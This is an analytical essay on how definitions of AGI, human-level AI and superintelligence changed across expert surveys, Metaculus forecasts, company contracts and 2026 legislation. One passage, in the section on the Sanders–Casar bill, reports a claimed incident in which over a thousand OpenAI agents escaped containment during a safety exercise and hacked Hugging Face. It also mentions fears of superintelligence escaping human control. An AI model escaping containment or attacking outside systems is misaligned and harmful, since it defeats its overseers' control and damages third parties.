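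Russell usually refused to give dates, partly because there is no clear threshold. Machines already exceed people in some areas, and Russell expected those areas to widen until the comparison with people stopped being useful. The estimate of about 80 years comes from a remark at a 2015 meeting that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within the lifetime of Russell's children. In the book, Russell calls this considerably more cautious than the typical researcher's view, since surveys pointed to human-level AI around the middle of the century. But Russell's estimate was for superintelligence, a harder target than human-level AI, which may explain some of the apparent caution.

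Ord was more careful with the definition. *The Precipice* gives the definition from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* next to its date of 2061, so readers can see that the 2016 survey asked about every task. Ord adds that the date is better evidence of what experts find plausible than of when AGI will come. Later in the book, though, Ord summarizes expert opinion as roughly a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the coming century. That target is easier and allows decades more time, so someone who agreed with the 2016 survey should give it well over 50%. Ord's lower figure seems deliberately cautious, but it no longer represents the survey's forecast.

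### Ford's informal poll

Ford did the interviews between February and August 2018. The interviewees included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio and the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, as well as Bostrom, Russell and Kurzweil. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, and seven had worked for Google or its parent company. Not all of them were AI researchers; Bryan Johnson, for example, ran a company developing brain interfaces.

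In the introduction, the question is "What year do you think human-level AI might be achieved", with a probability of 50%. The results section describes it as a best guess for when there would be at least a 50% probability of "artificial general intelligence (or human-level AI)". Neither version defines either term. In the printed conversation with Bengio, Ford asks for the timescale for AGI and a best guess, without mentioning a probability. Bengio declined, saying that "we have no clue", and ruled out only the next few years.

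Five people refused to name a year. Of the 18 who named one, 16 preferred to stay anonymous. The two who went on the record gave the earliest and latest years. Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

| Guess | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040 | One each |
| 2068 | Three |
| 2080, 2088 | One each |
| 2098 | Two |
| 2118 | Three |
| 2168 | Two |
| 2188, 2200 | One each |

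The mean forecast is 2099, or 81 years after the interviews. The median, which Ford doesn't give, is 2093, halfway between 2088 and 2098. Leaving out Kurzweil's early date and Brooks's late one would lower the mean only to about 2098, because the two nearly cancel out.

The guesses are rough. Thirteen of the 18 are a whole number of decades from 2018, so most people seem to have thought in terms like "50 years" or "100 years" rather than calendar years. The median is also uncertain because five people declined to guess. For all 23 people, it would be 2068 if those five expected AGI very soon and 2118 if they expected it very late.

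None of the interviewees chose a year between 2040 and 2068, but Ford noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050. He called the interviewees "quite pessimistic" by comparison, and suggested this might be because the other surveys had many more participants and may have included people from outside AI research.

The gap remains when medians are compared. The other surveys generally reported medians, and a few very late answers can pull a mean far beyond the median, as they did in the 2012–13 poll. But Ford's median is almost as late as the mean and 53 years later than that poll's median.

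The age of the other surveys may matter more. Ford took them from AI Impacts' online collection, *AI Timeline Surveys*. The surveys there that asked for the years with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance date from 2009 to 2012, except for the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts describes their subject as human-level AI "or a similar concept", which gives some idea of how much the definitions vary. The 2016 survey used the strictest definition, and its date of 2061 was still more than 30 years before Ford's median.

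People may also have given different dates in private than in public. *Superintelligence reading group 2* compared surveys with public statements by similar groups of people and found that the survey dates were up to 23 years later. It explained this by saying that few people bother to write a book about something exciting that won't happen for a long time. The people who gave Ford anonymous guesses were under no such pressure. But most of the earlier surveys were probably fairly private too, so privacy can explain at most part of the gap. The rest must come from who answered and what they thought "human-level AI" meant.

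### What the interviewees had in mind

Ford's glossary defines AGI as "a true thinking machine" and treats human-level AI and strong AI as rough synonyms. Its examples are all fictional, including HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the starship *Enterprise*'s main computer, and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. Ford thought all of them could pass the Turing test. Only some of them have bodies. Ford wrote the glossary for readers, and nothing in the printed question tied the interviewees to it.

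Ford's description of AGI also differs greatly from the 2007 one. Pennachin and Goertzel didn't require a system to pass for a person, but all the examples in Ford's glossary can. A machine with broad abilities but a clearly nonhuman manner would have been a major success for the people who popularised the term, yet it would fit Ford's description poorly.

Bengio's target was machines that understand the world as well as people do. In the interview, he describes the machines of the time as falling short of this and missing basic ingredients such as a grasp of cause and effect. Someone who has never had a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do, and Bengio wanted machines that could do the same. A system that did most office jobs by drawing on an enormous store of examples might meet the 2012–13 definition of HLMI and still lack the understanding he wanted.

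According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's forecast "nonsense" and thought that machines in 2029 would be only as smart as a mouse. In 2005, Kurzweil had defined strong AI as having the full range of human intelligence. These two descriptions are vague, but both concern something like a whole human mind, and Brooks was directly contradicting Kurzweil about machines in 2029. They disagreed about how fast AI would progress, so most of the 171-year gap between their forecasts would probably have remained even if they had shared a definition.

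For other interviewees the wording could have made a large difference. In 2022 LeCun wrote that "AGI" should be retired in favour of "human-level AI", because human intelligence is itself specialised and there is "no such thing as AGI". Anyone who took that view literally in 2018 could have given a date for human-level AI and "never" for AGI, although Ford's question offered the two as equivalents. Bostrom had already published dates for a machine that could do most professions, and may have been thinking of that machine or a more capable one. Johnson objected to the word "intelligence" itself as too limiting, because people associate it with IQ. (The conversation at that point was about improving human beings, so it says little about how Johnson would have judged a machine.)

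All 18 guesses compare the machine to a human, but it isn't clear whether it had to do manual work, whether it had to match an average person or an expert, or whether it had to cost less than an employee. Sixteen of the guesses are anonymous, so readers can't match them to the interviews and sort them by definition. Ford called the survey "very informal", and it is better evidence of how widely leading figures disagreed in 2018 than of when they expected any particular machine.

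### How a survey's date became the title of *2062*

Tegmark and Walsh both pair a forecast date from a survey with their own description of what was forecast. Walsh's book is easier to check because the survey and its exact wording are public.

Toby Walsh's book *2062* presents that year as the one by which experts expect machines to be as intelligent as people. The year comes from Walsh's 2017 survey, in which AI experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061 and robotics experts by 2065. But the survey used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a machine can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

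A machine would meet the survey's definition if it could do 60% of professions, including bookkeeping, driving, shop work and routine nursing, about as well as an ordinary employee. But if it couldn't do scientific research or run a company, and its engineers needed months to prepare it for each new job, few people would call it as intelligent as they are. A new employee can learn many of the same jobs in weeks, and some people do the remaining 40% of professions very well.

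"As intelligent as people" is therefore normally the harder target, and the experts' date for it should be later than the date they gave for machines that can do most professions. But an expert who expected robotics to lag far behind could reverse the order, because a machine without a body might match people in intelligence and still be unable to do most of them.

The survey had no question about how much later the date would be, but its other answers allow a rough illustration. The AI experts gave the machine they were asked about a 50% chance of existing by 2061 and a 90% chance by 2109. Suppose an expert with those views thinks that, whenever such a machine exists, there is a 70% chance that some machine is also as intelligent as people. The probability of a machine as intelligent as people is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, by 2061. It reaches 50% only when the probability of the first machine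 reaches about 71%, which happens around 2087 on a straight line between the two survey dates.

| Chance that a machine as intelligent as people exists, given one that meets the survey's definition | 50% year for a machine as intelligent as people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2061 |
| 90% | 2068 |
| 70% | 2087 |
| 50% | After 2109 |

These dates are not forecasts, because they treat the group's medians as one person's opinion and hold the chance in the left-hand column constant. That chance would probably rise over time, which would bring the later dates forward somewhat. But a reader who takes the title as a forecast of machines "as intelligent as us" has to assume that the two targets always arrive together, as in the first row. An expert who saw even a modest difference between the targets could have given the survey the same answers and disagreed with the title by 25 years.

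## "Superintelligence": from a later stage to a near synonym of AGI

In the books and surveys of the 2010s, superintelligence was a stage that would follow human-level AI, perhaps within months or after decades. By 2026, some people used "AGI" to mean what Bostrom had called superintelligence, and a bill in the US Congress defined "superintelligence" in much the same words another bill had used for AGI.

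### A wide margin in nearly everything

Bostrom's 2014 book tentatively defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans' cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by Müller and Bostrom. "Greatly exceeds" requires a wide margin, so drafting contracts slightly better than the best lawyers would not be enough, but the definition gives no measure of the margin. "Virtually all" allows for a few domains where a wide margin is impossible, such as noughts and crosses, in which a careful child can draw against any opponent. It still rules out specialised systems such as chess programs. The definition covers only cognitive performance, so a superintelligence need not be able to do manual work.

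For their 2012–13 poll, Müller and Bostrom described a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". "Every human" explicitly includes the best people, which the book's "humans" leaves open. But "most professions" is looser than "virtually all domains". A machine that was far better than every accountant, translator and engineer could qualify even if it were poor at politics or comedy.

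The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked about AI that would perform "vastly better than humans in all tasks". This is the strictest of the three on breadth. Taken literally, it is impossible to meet, because humans can already play noughts and crosses perfectly.

The same survey's definition of HLMI overlaps with the older notions of superintelligence. Grace and colleagues wanted it to capture "human-level AI", but it requires machines to outdo human workers at every task, which is broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains". It doesn't require Bostrom's wide margin, but machines would probably have that in most fields by the time they qualified, and could have had it for decades. The surveyed researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as human operators in about 8 years, but they didn't expect HLMI for 45, which would leave about 37 years for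 AI to keep improving at telephone banking while it caught up elsewhere.

Someone could therefore expect superintelligence in the 2012–13 sense to arrive *before* HLMI in the 2016 sense. A machine that was far better than everyone at most professions but couldn't install a kitchen would be a superintelligence but not HLMI. HLMI could also exist without superintelligence, because a collection of separate machines, each slightly better and cheaper than an ordinary worker at one job, would count as HLMI without greatly exceeding anyone.

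### How long after human-level AI?

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of it. The medians were 10% and 75%, and the means were 19% and 62%. The groups disagreed considerably about the longer period:

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Delay with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
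| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | About 15 years |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 10% | 60% | About 24 years |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5% | 55% | About 27 years |
| 100 most-cited authors | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 10% | 75% | About 19 years |

(The last column assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between the two answers.)

The AGI conference participants expected HLMI sooner than the most-cited authors did, and a shorter delay between HLMI and superintelligence. Adding each group's delay to its HLMI date gives superintelligence in 2055 for the conference participants and 2080 for the most-cited authors. The gap between the groups is 25 years for superintelligence, compared with 10 years for HLMI.

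The 2016 respondents also gave a median of 10% for superintelligence within two years of HLMI, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 25%. This median matches the earlier poll's, but the two are hard to compare because the start and end points differed. The earlier respondents imagined AI going from the level of a typical worker to far above every human. The 2016 survey had a higher starting point, AI better than human workers at everything, but also a higher endpoint, AI vastly better than humans at everything. The main argument for a short delay is that AI able to do AI research would set off an "intelligence explosion". Half of the 2016 respondents called this argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% called it likely or quite likely.

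More recent estimates of the delay are much shorter. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) estimate the time between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2026 their estimate was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the forecast running from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. The estimate had been 42.2 months in November 2024 and 32.6 in October 2025.

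The 28 months cover a very large improvement. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) summarises the starting point as a single system that can pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the maths SAT, solve a set of language-comprehension problems and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The column calls this easier than being fully human-level. The endpoint is an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including cooking and professional sport, though it may design robots to do them.

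Metaculus starts from a lower bar than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, which should make the delay longer, yet the Metaculus estimate is a small fraction of the 19 years implied by their poll. Metaculus also has a lower endpoint, since a system only has to equal the best humans. But the definitions are unlikely to explain such a large difference, and Metaculus forecasters probably expect faster progress after AGI than the experts of 2012–13 did.

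Even on Metaculus, the delay depends on what counts as superintelligence. A companion question is about a "superintelligent oracle", a system that only answers questions. In October 2025 the estimated delay for an oracle was 22.4 months, about 10 months less than for superintelligent AI. But the oracle estimate had risen from 19.7 months the year before while the main estimate fell, and fewer people had answered the companion question, so the size of the gap isn't very reliable.

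Metaculus also has a question about the first "general AI system", which is more demanding than weak AGI. The October 2026 estimates were September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for general AI. Adding the 28-month delay to the weak AGI date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, which few forecasters can have meant. This is partly because adding medians gives too early a date when the forecasts include a substantial chance of long delays, as these do. A proper combination could well put superintelligence after general AI. The questions also attracted different groups of forecasters, with about 1,900 people forecasting general AI and only 357 forecasting the delay. Still, the two dates are close enough that a reader could treat them as forecasts of the same thing.

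### How the two terms came together

When OpenAI said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, it still used the word for something well beyond AGI. In September 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Both statements were about what was possible, so neither gives a year by which superintelligence was thought 50% likely.

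The public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in October 2025 also kept the older meaning. It described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is nearly Bostrom's definition. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted their words.

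Meanwhile, some people had begun to expect more of "AGI". The Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean "ASI" (artificial superintelligence), while others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Joscha Bach, who helped to pioneer AGI research and whom Musser also interviewed, thinks that current systems aren't yet general. To Bach, a truly intelligent system would learn and reason "much better than us" after reading far less. By that standard, a machine that only equalled people would fall short. The pioneers had always expected AGI to develop into superintelligence, but they had treated superintelligence as a later stage.

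Proposed legislation also brought the terms closer together, in this case by lowering the threshold for superintelligence. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI might have arrived, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" people's cognitive abilities in "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

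A system that matches people is human-level AI by almost any older definition. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a Senate defence bill from July 2025 that defines AGI as AI with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". "Most" is, if anything, a stricter requirement than "a broad range", so the 2025 bill's AGI may have to be broader than the 2026 summary's superintelligence. Congress Docket summarises another 2025 Senate bill with a stricter definition of superintelligence, which includes superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for a long time.

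Other descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill set a slightly higher standard. Sanders's office spoke of systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill introduced later that month as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is stricter than the summary because matching people is no longer enough, but it still has no equivalent of Bostrom's "greatly".

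A low threshold makes more sense in a ban than in a forecast, because lawmakers who think superintelligence could escape human control have reason to act before a system is far more capable than people. The sponsors were also reacting to existing systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

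The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, meaning any that could lead to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate such research, and argues that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that the leading labs already develop. The separate list of precursors suggests that the sponsors see superintelligence as a later stage than systems with these traits, even though their definition puts it close to AGI.

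### A system that is brilliant at mathematics and uneven elsewhere

A system would meet some of the definitions but not others if it proved theorems and wrote software better than anyone alive, did most other desk work about as well as a competent professional but with some strange mistakes, and had no body. The leading models of 2026 are roughly like this.

| Definition of superintelligence | Standard to reach | Breadth | Does the system qualify? |
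|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceed humans | Virtually all cognitive domains | No |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Greatly surpass every human | Most professions | No |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 | Be vastly better than humans | All tasks | No |
| Metaculus | Equal the best humans | Any task people could do in 2021 | No |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 2026 | Match humans | A broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
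| The bill as introduced, 2026 | Beat humans | Most domains or tasks | Depends on which humans |

The system outperforms people by as much as Bostrom's definition requires, but only in mathematics and programming. Under the introduced bill, it would probably qualify if "human" meant an ordinary person attempting tasks outside their own job, but probably not if the word meant a professional in each field, because outside mathematics and programming the system only matches professionals.

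Ben Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra did himself and that Astra was just faster. Bostrom's book counted a system as superintelligent for its speed only if it could do everything a human mind can do. Goertzel thought Astra lacked a creative spark, so by his account it wouldn't qualify on speed.

This mixture of abilities would have surprised many researchers in 2016. They expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, only two years less than for HLMI. If they had been right, superhuman mathematics would have been a sign that machines could do nearly everything else. Because mathematics came early instead, readers can now infer little about a system's other abilities when it is called "superhuman" at some tasks.

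### Old AGI dates beside new superintelligence dates

*Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, lists predictions of when "AGI or superintelligent AI" will arrive. They include a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027 from Metaculus and a range of 2028 to 2043 from Bengio. The Metaculus forecast is for a system that needs only 600 on the maths SAT and a few other test results, so a reader can't tell from Bengio's later dates how much he disagrees with the Metaculus forecasters.

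Comparing forecasts from different decades creates the same problem. The 2012–13 poll's date for HLMI was 2040, and the Metaculus estimates of October 2026 imply superintelligence in January 2030. Side by side, these suggest that expectations have moved forward by ten years. But the poll's respondents also expected a delay of about 19 years between HLMI and superintelligence, which puts their superintelligence date at about 2059. Compared with that, the change is nearly 30 years. (Both superintelligence dates come from adding medians, so both are probably somewhat too early, and the two definitions still differ.)

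The correction would be a mistake if the newer forecaster used "superintelligence" as the Sanders–Casar summary does, to mean a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Such a system is much closer to the HLMI of 2012–13, so 2040 would be the better date for comparison.

Comparing an old superintelligence date with a new AGI date causes the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave 2050 for AGI, which is nine years earlier than the old poll's implied date for superintelligence but ten years later than its date for HLMI. Someone who used the superintelligence date could report that experts had come to expect faster AI progress, when the comparison with HLMI, which is closer in meaning to AGI, suggests the opposite.

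## Definitions used in forecasts since 2020

Apart from the repeat surveys by Grace and colleagues, prominent forecasts since 2020 rarely use the older definitions of HLMI. Forecasters instead ask about economic growth, paid work, scores on tests of human abilities, AI research, or a fixed list of tasks that includes building a model Ferrari. A few of these definitions predate 2020, but they matter mostly for later forecasts.

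### Transformative AI and economic growth

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A set of narrow programs could meet this definition by speeding up science enough. A machine that matched people at everything might not meet it if the machine was so expensive to run that hardly anyone used it.

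Karnofsky also listed more concrete criteria for transformative AI. One was AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. This removes the ambiguity of "most human professions" in the 2012–13 poll. The job and wage criteria can still give different results, because rich countries account for a much larger share of the world's wages than of its workers. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The essay's 2036 date is therefore closer to a 10% estimate than a 50% one, and shouldn't be compared with median forecasts.

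Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the definition in a 2020 draft report. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra therefore counted software as transformative if it would cause another tenfold acceleration, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. An increase from 2.5% to 25% would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 28 years to about three.

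Cotra's definition requires that growth would reach 20–30% if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. If licensing rules kept such software out of hospitals and courts and growth stayed at 4%, transformative AI would still have arrived by this definition, but nobody could tell from the growth figures.

Cotra's 50% year was around 2050, based on estimates of how much computing power it would take to train such software and when somebody could afford that much. The forecasts from the 2012–13 poll and the 2026 panel were also close to mid-century, but each of the three was for a different kind of technology.

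### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the closest of the later definitions to Müller and Bostrom's, and it is mostly stricter. The systems have to work largely on their own and outperform people, whereas the HLMI of 2012–13 only had to equal them. But the plural "systems" seems to allow a different machine for each job. The definition leaves open whether "humans" are ordinary workers or the best ones, whether physical work counts, and how much the machines may cost.

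Other versions of this definition differ in ways that could change a forecast date. Sarma and colleagues call their definition similar to the charter's, but they accept work "at or above human level", so equalling people is enough, and they emphasize task performance rather than pursuing goals independently. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. A program without a body could meet that description and still be unable to do most paid work, if enough of that work is physical.

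In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether the promise applies therefore depends on a forecast, which depends partly on how the forecaster interprets "most economically valuable work".

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition of AGI for their contract. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies didn't publish the wording. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under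 a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to a definition much like the charter's, so AGI may have had to meet both conditions.

Whether a system passes a profit test depends on the company's market as well as its technology. If a rival sold an equally good model at cost, OpenAI might earn very little from a system that could do everybody's job. A narrow product that sold very well could also have passed, because the test didn't require outperforming humans. Because the test was about the *ability* to generate profits, somebody would have had to forecast the profits to decide whether AGI had arrived. According to the Decoder, OpenAI didn't then expect an annual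 profit until 2029, so a system could easily have met the charter's definition of AGI years before the contract's.

The companies changed the arrangement twice. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models made after AGI, would last through 2032, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI. In February, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement that kept the contractual definition and the process unchanged but did not include the definition.

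In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced fixed dates instead. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, telling journalists that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles also give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

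In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the outlook of a fringe movement. The Microsoft contract is good evidence for the point about finances, since its definition decided who got paid. The argument applies less well to the definitions that forecasting organisations use, because these organisations don't build the systems and their definitions are specific enough for an outsider to dispute.

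### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also defined AGI by paid work for its 2026 panel, but in far more detail than OpenAI. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

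The word "every" probably makes the most difference. A system that could do 99% of the tasks of accountants, lawyers and programmers, but only 85% of those of air traffic controllers, would not count as AGI. Under the 2012–13 definition, falling short in one occupation would not have ruled it out. The 90% rule is more lenient, but it doesn't weight the tasks, so the 10% that the system can't do might take up half of someone's working week.

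The definition compares the system with professionals of 2025, so the human standard stays fixed. If accountants in 2035 use AI to work three times as fast, the system still only has to beat accountants as they were in 2025. None of the HLMI definitions of 2012–2016 fixes a year for the comparison, so their human standard could rise as the technology improves.

A footnote in the institute's article gives a different definition, under which a commercial system must beat the best people at the great majority of non-physical work. This is stricter than a top-tenth standard, since in a profession of 100,000 people about 10,000 are in the top tenth and perhaps one is the best. The footnote is looser in two other ways, because it omits the cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. Quoting the panel's date with the footnote's definition would still probably make the experts look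 more optimistic than they were.

The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their conditional median was 2047.

Without the condition, the experts' probabilities come to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the overall probability at 50% in 2057 or 2058, which is the better year to compare with 2040 from the 2012–13 poll.

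A majority vote of the panel settles the question, so it has a clear answer, unlike the questions in the older surveys. But this means the panellists were predicting a vote as well as the technology. The vote could come late, because nobody is likely to test a system in every desk-based occupation as soon as it goes on sale. A system might meet the definition for a year or two before most of the panel accepted that it did. The vote could also come early, if panellists were so impressed by a system's work in law and medicine that they overlooked a few occupations it couldn't manage. Most of the panellists in 2050 will be different people, and they may read the definition differently.

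### Levels and test scores

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with five levels instead of a single threshold: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. "Emerging AGI" only has to match or somewhat exceed an unskilled person, and the researchers put ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 at that level. "Competent AGI" has to reach the median of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. The scale covers non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and sets no cost limit.

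A forecast of "AGI" on this scale therefore means little unless it specifies a level. By the lowest level, AGI existed before most of the forecasts in this period were made. The 2026 panel's definition is closest to "expert AGI", which also uses the 90th percentile, but the panel added the conditions about cost, sale and coverage of every occupation.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. He thought that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a system can acquire skill through enough practice. A program trained on a vast number of tax returns might do an accountant's job perfectly and still do badly by this standard. It would still count towards the 2012–13 definition of HLMI or the panel's definition of AGI, because both depend on the work a machine can do, not on how it learned to do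 it.

*A Definition of AGI* covers both learning and existing knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to equal a "well-educated adult" in the range and level of its mental abilities. They divide human ability into ten parts using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each part is worth 10 of the 100 points.

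| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score rose by 30 points between the two models, but extending that trend to 100 would be a poor way to forecast AGI because speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve. An AI with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 and still not be AGI. The three memory rows account for 22 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, so the date of AGI depends heavily on whether someone finds a way for models to keep learning after training.

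The scale also caps the score for each field. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, so a later model that proves new theorems would get the same ten points. Superhuman ability in one field therefore can't make up for weakness in another, although a company's profits or the world's growth rate might well reflect that ability.

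Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and don't treat the score as a forecast of automation. They leave out physical skills and test for abilities that educated people commonly have, not for the combined expertise of all educated people. The standard is still demanding, because an educated adult with a poor memory or no ear for music would presumably score less than 100.

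In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, proposed a similar profile. According to Huxiu, it compares a system with ordinary people on ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties they thought most lacked good tests. They judged current models better than most people at mathematics and factual recall, and worse at learning from new experience and reading social situations. Both profiles would have suited the pioneers of the 2000s, who cared about how a system thinks as well as what it can do.

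### AI that does AI research

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development often give dates for the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model of December 2025 has a series of milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automate the research as well, so that the project no longer needs human researchers |
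| Superintelligent AI researcher | Lead the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last definition is close to Bostrom's from 2014, but it also specifies how far ahead the AI has to be, which is hard to measure. If the best translator is somewhat better than a median one, for example, it isn't obvious what being ahead by twice that difference would look like.

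An automated coder could be useless at law or nursing, so a forecast of when one will arrive is not a forecast of AGI in any of the older senses. The definition is much looser than the HLMI of 2012–13 on breadth but much stricter on level, since people who write code for a leading AI project are far from typical workers. Unlike the 2026 panel's AGI, an automated coder also doesn't have to be on sale, so a company could have one for months before its customers did. The fourth milestone is better suited to comparison with AGI forecasts, and the forecast by Lifland and colleagues from November 2026 is for something very similar.

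Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he thinks sounds too much like science fiction. In a 2024 essay he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It could work on its own for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected it to do 50 to 100 years' worth of biological research in 5 to 10 years.

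This definition is unusual because it specifies a number of copies, so meeting it depends on the supply of computer chips as well as on the model. A single genius-level system that needed a whole data centre to run would meet the requirement for ability but not the one for number of copies. Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI is late 2026 or early 2027, over 30 years before the 2016 survey's date of 2061 for HLMI. However, the survey's definition of HLMI also included physical work, such as installing a kitchen.

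OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes rather than look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. Until they do, nobody outside the company can check whether they have met the target, and the date isn't useful in a table of AGI forecasts.

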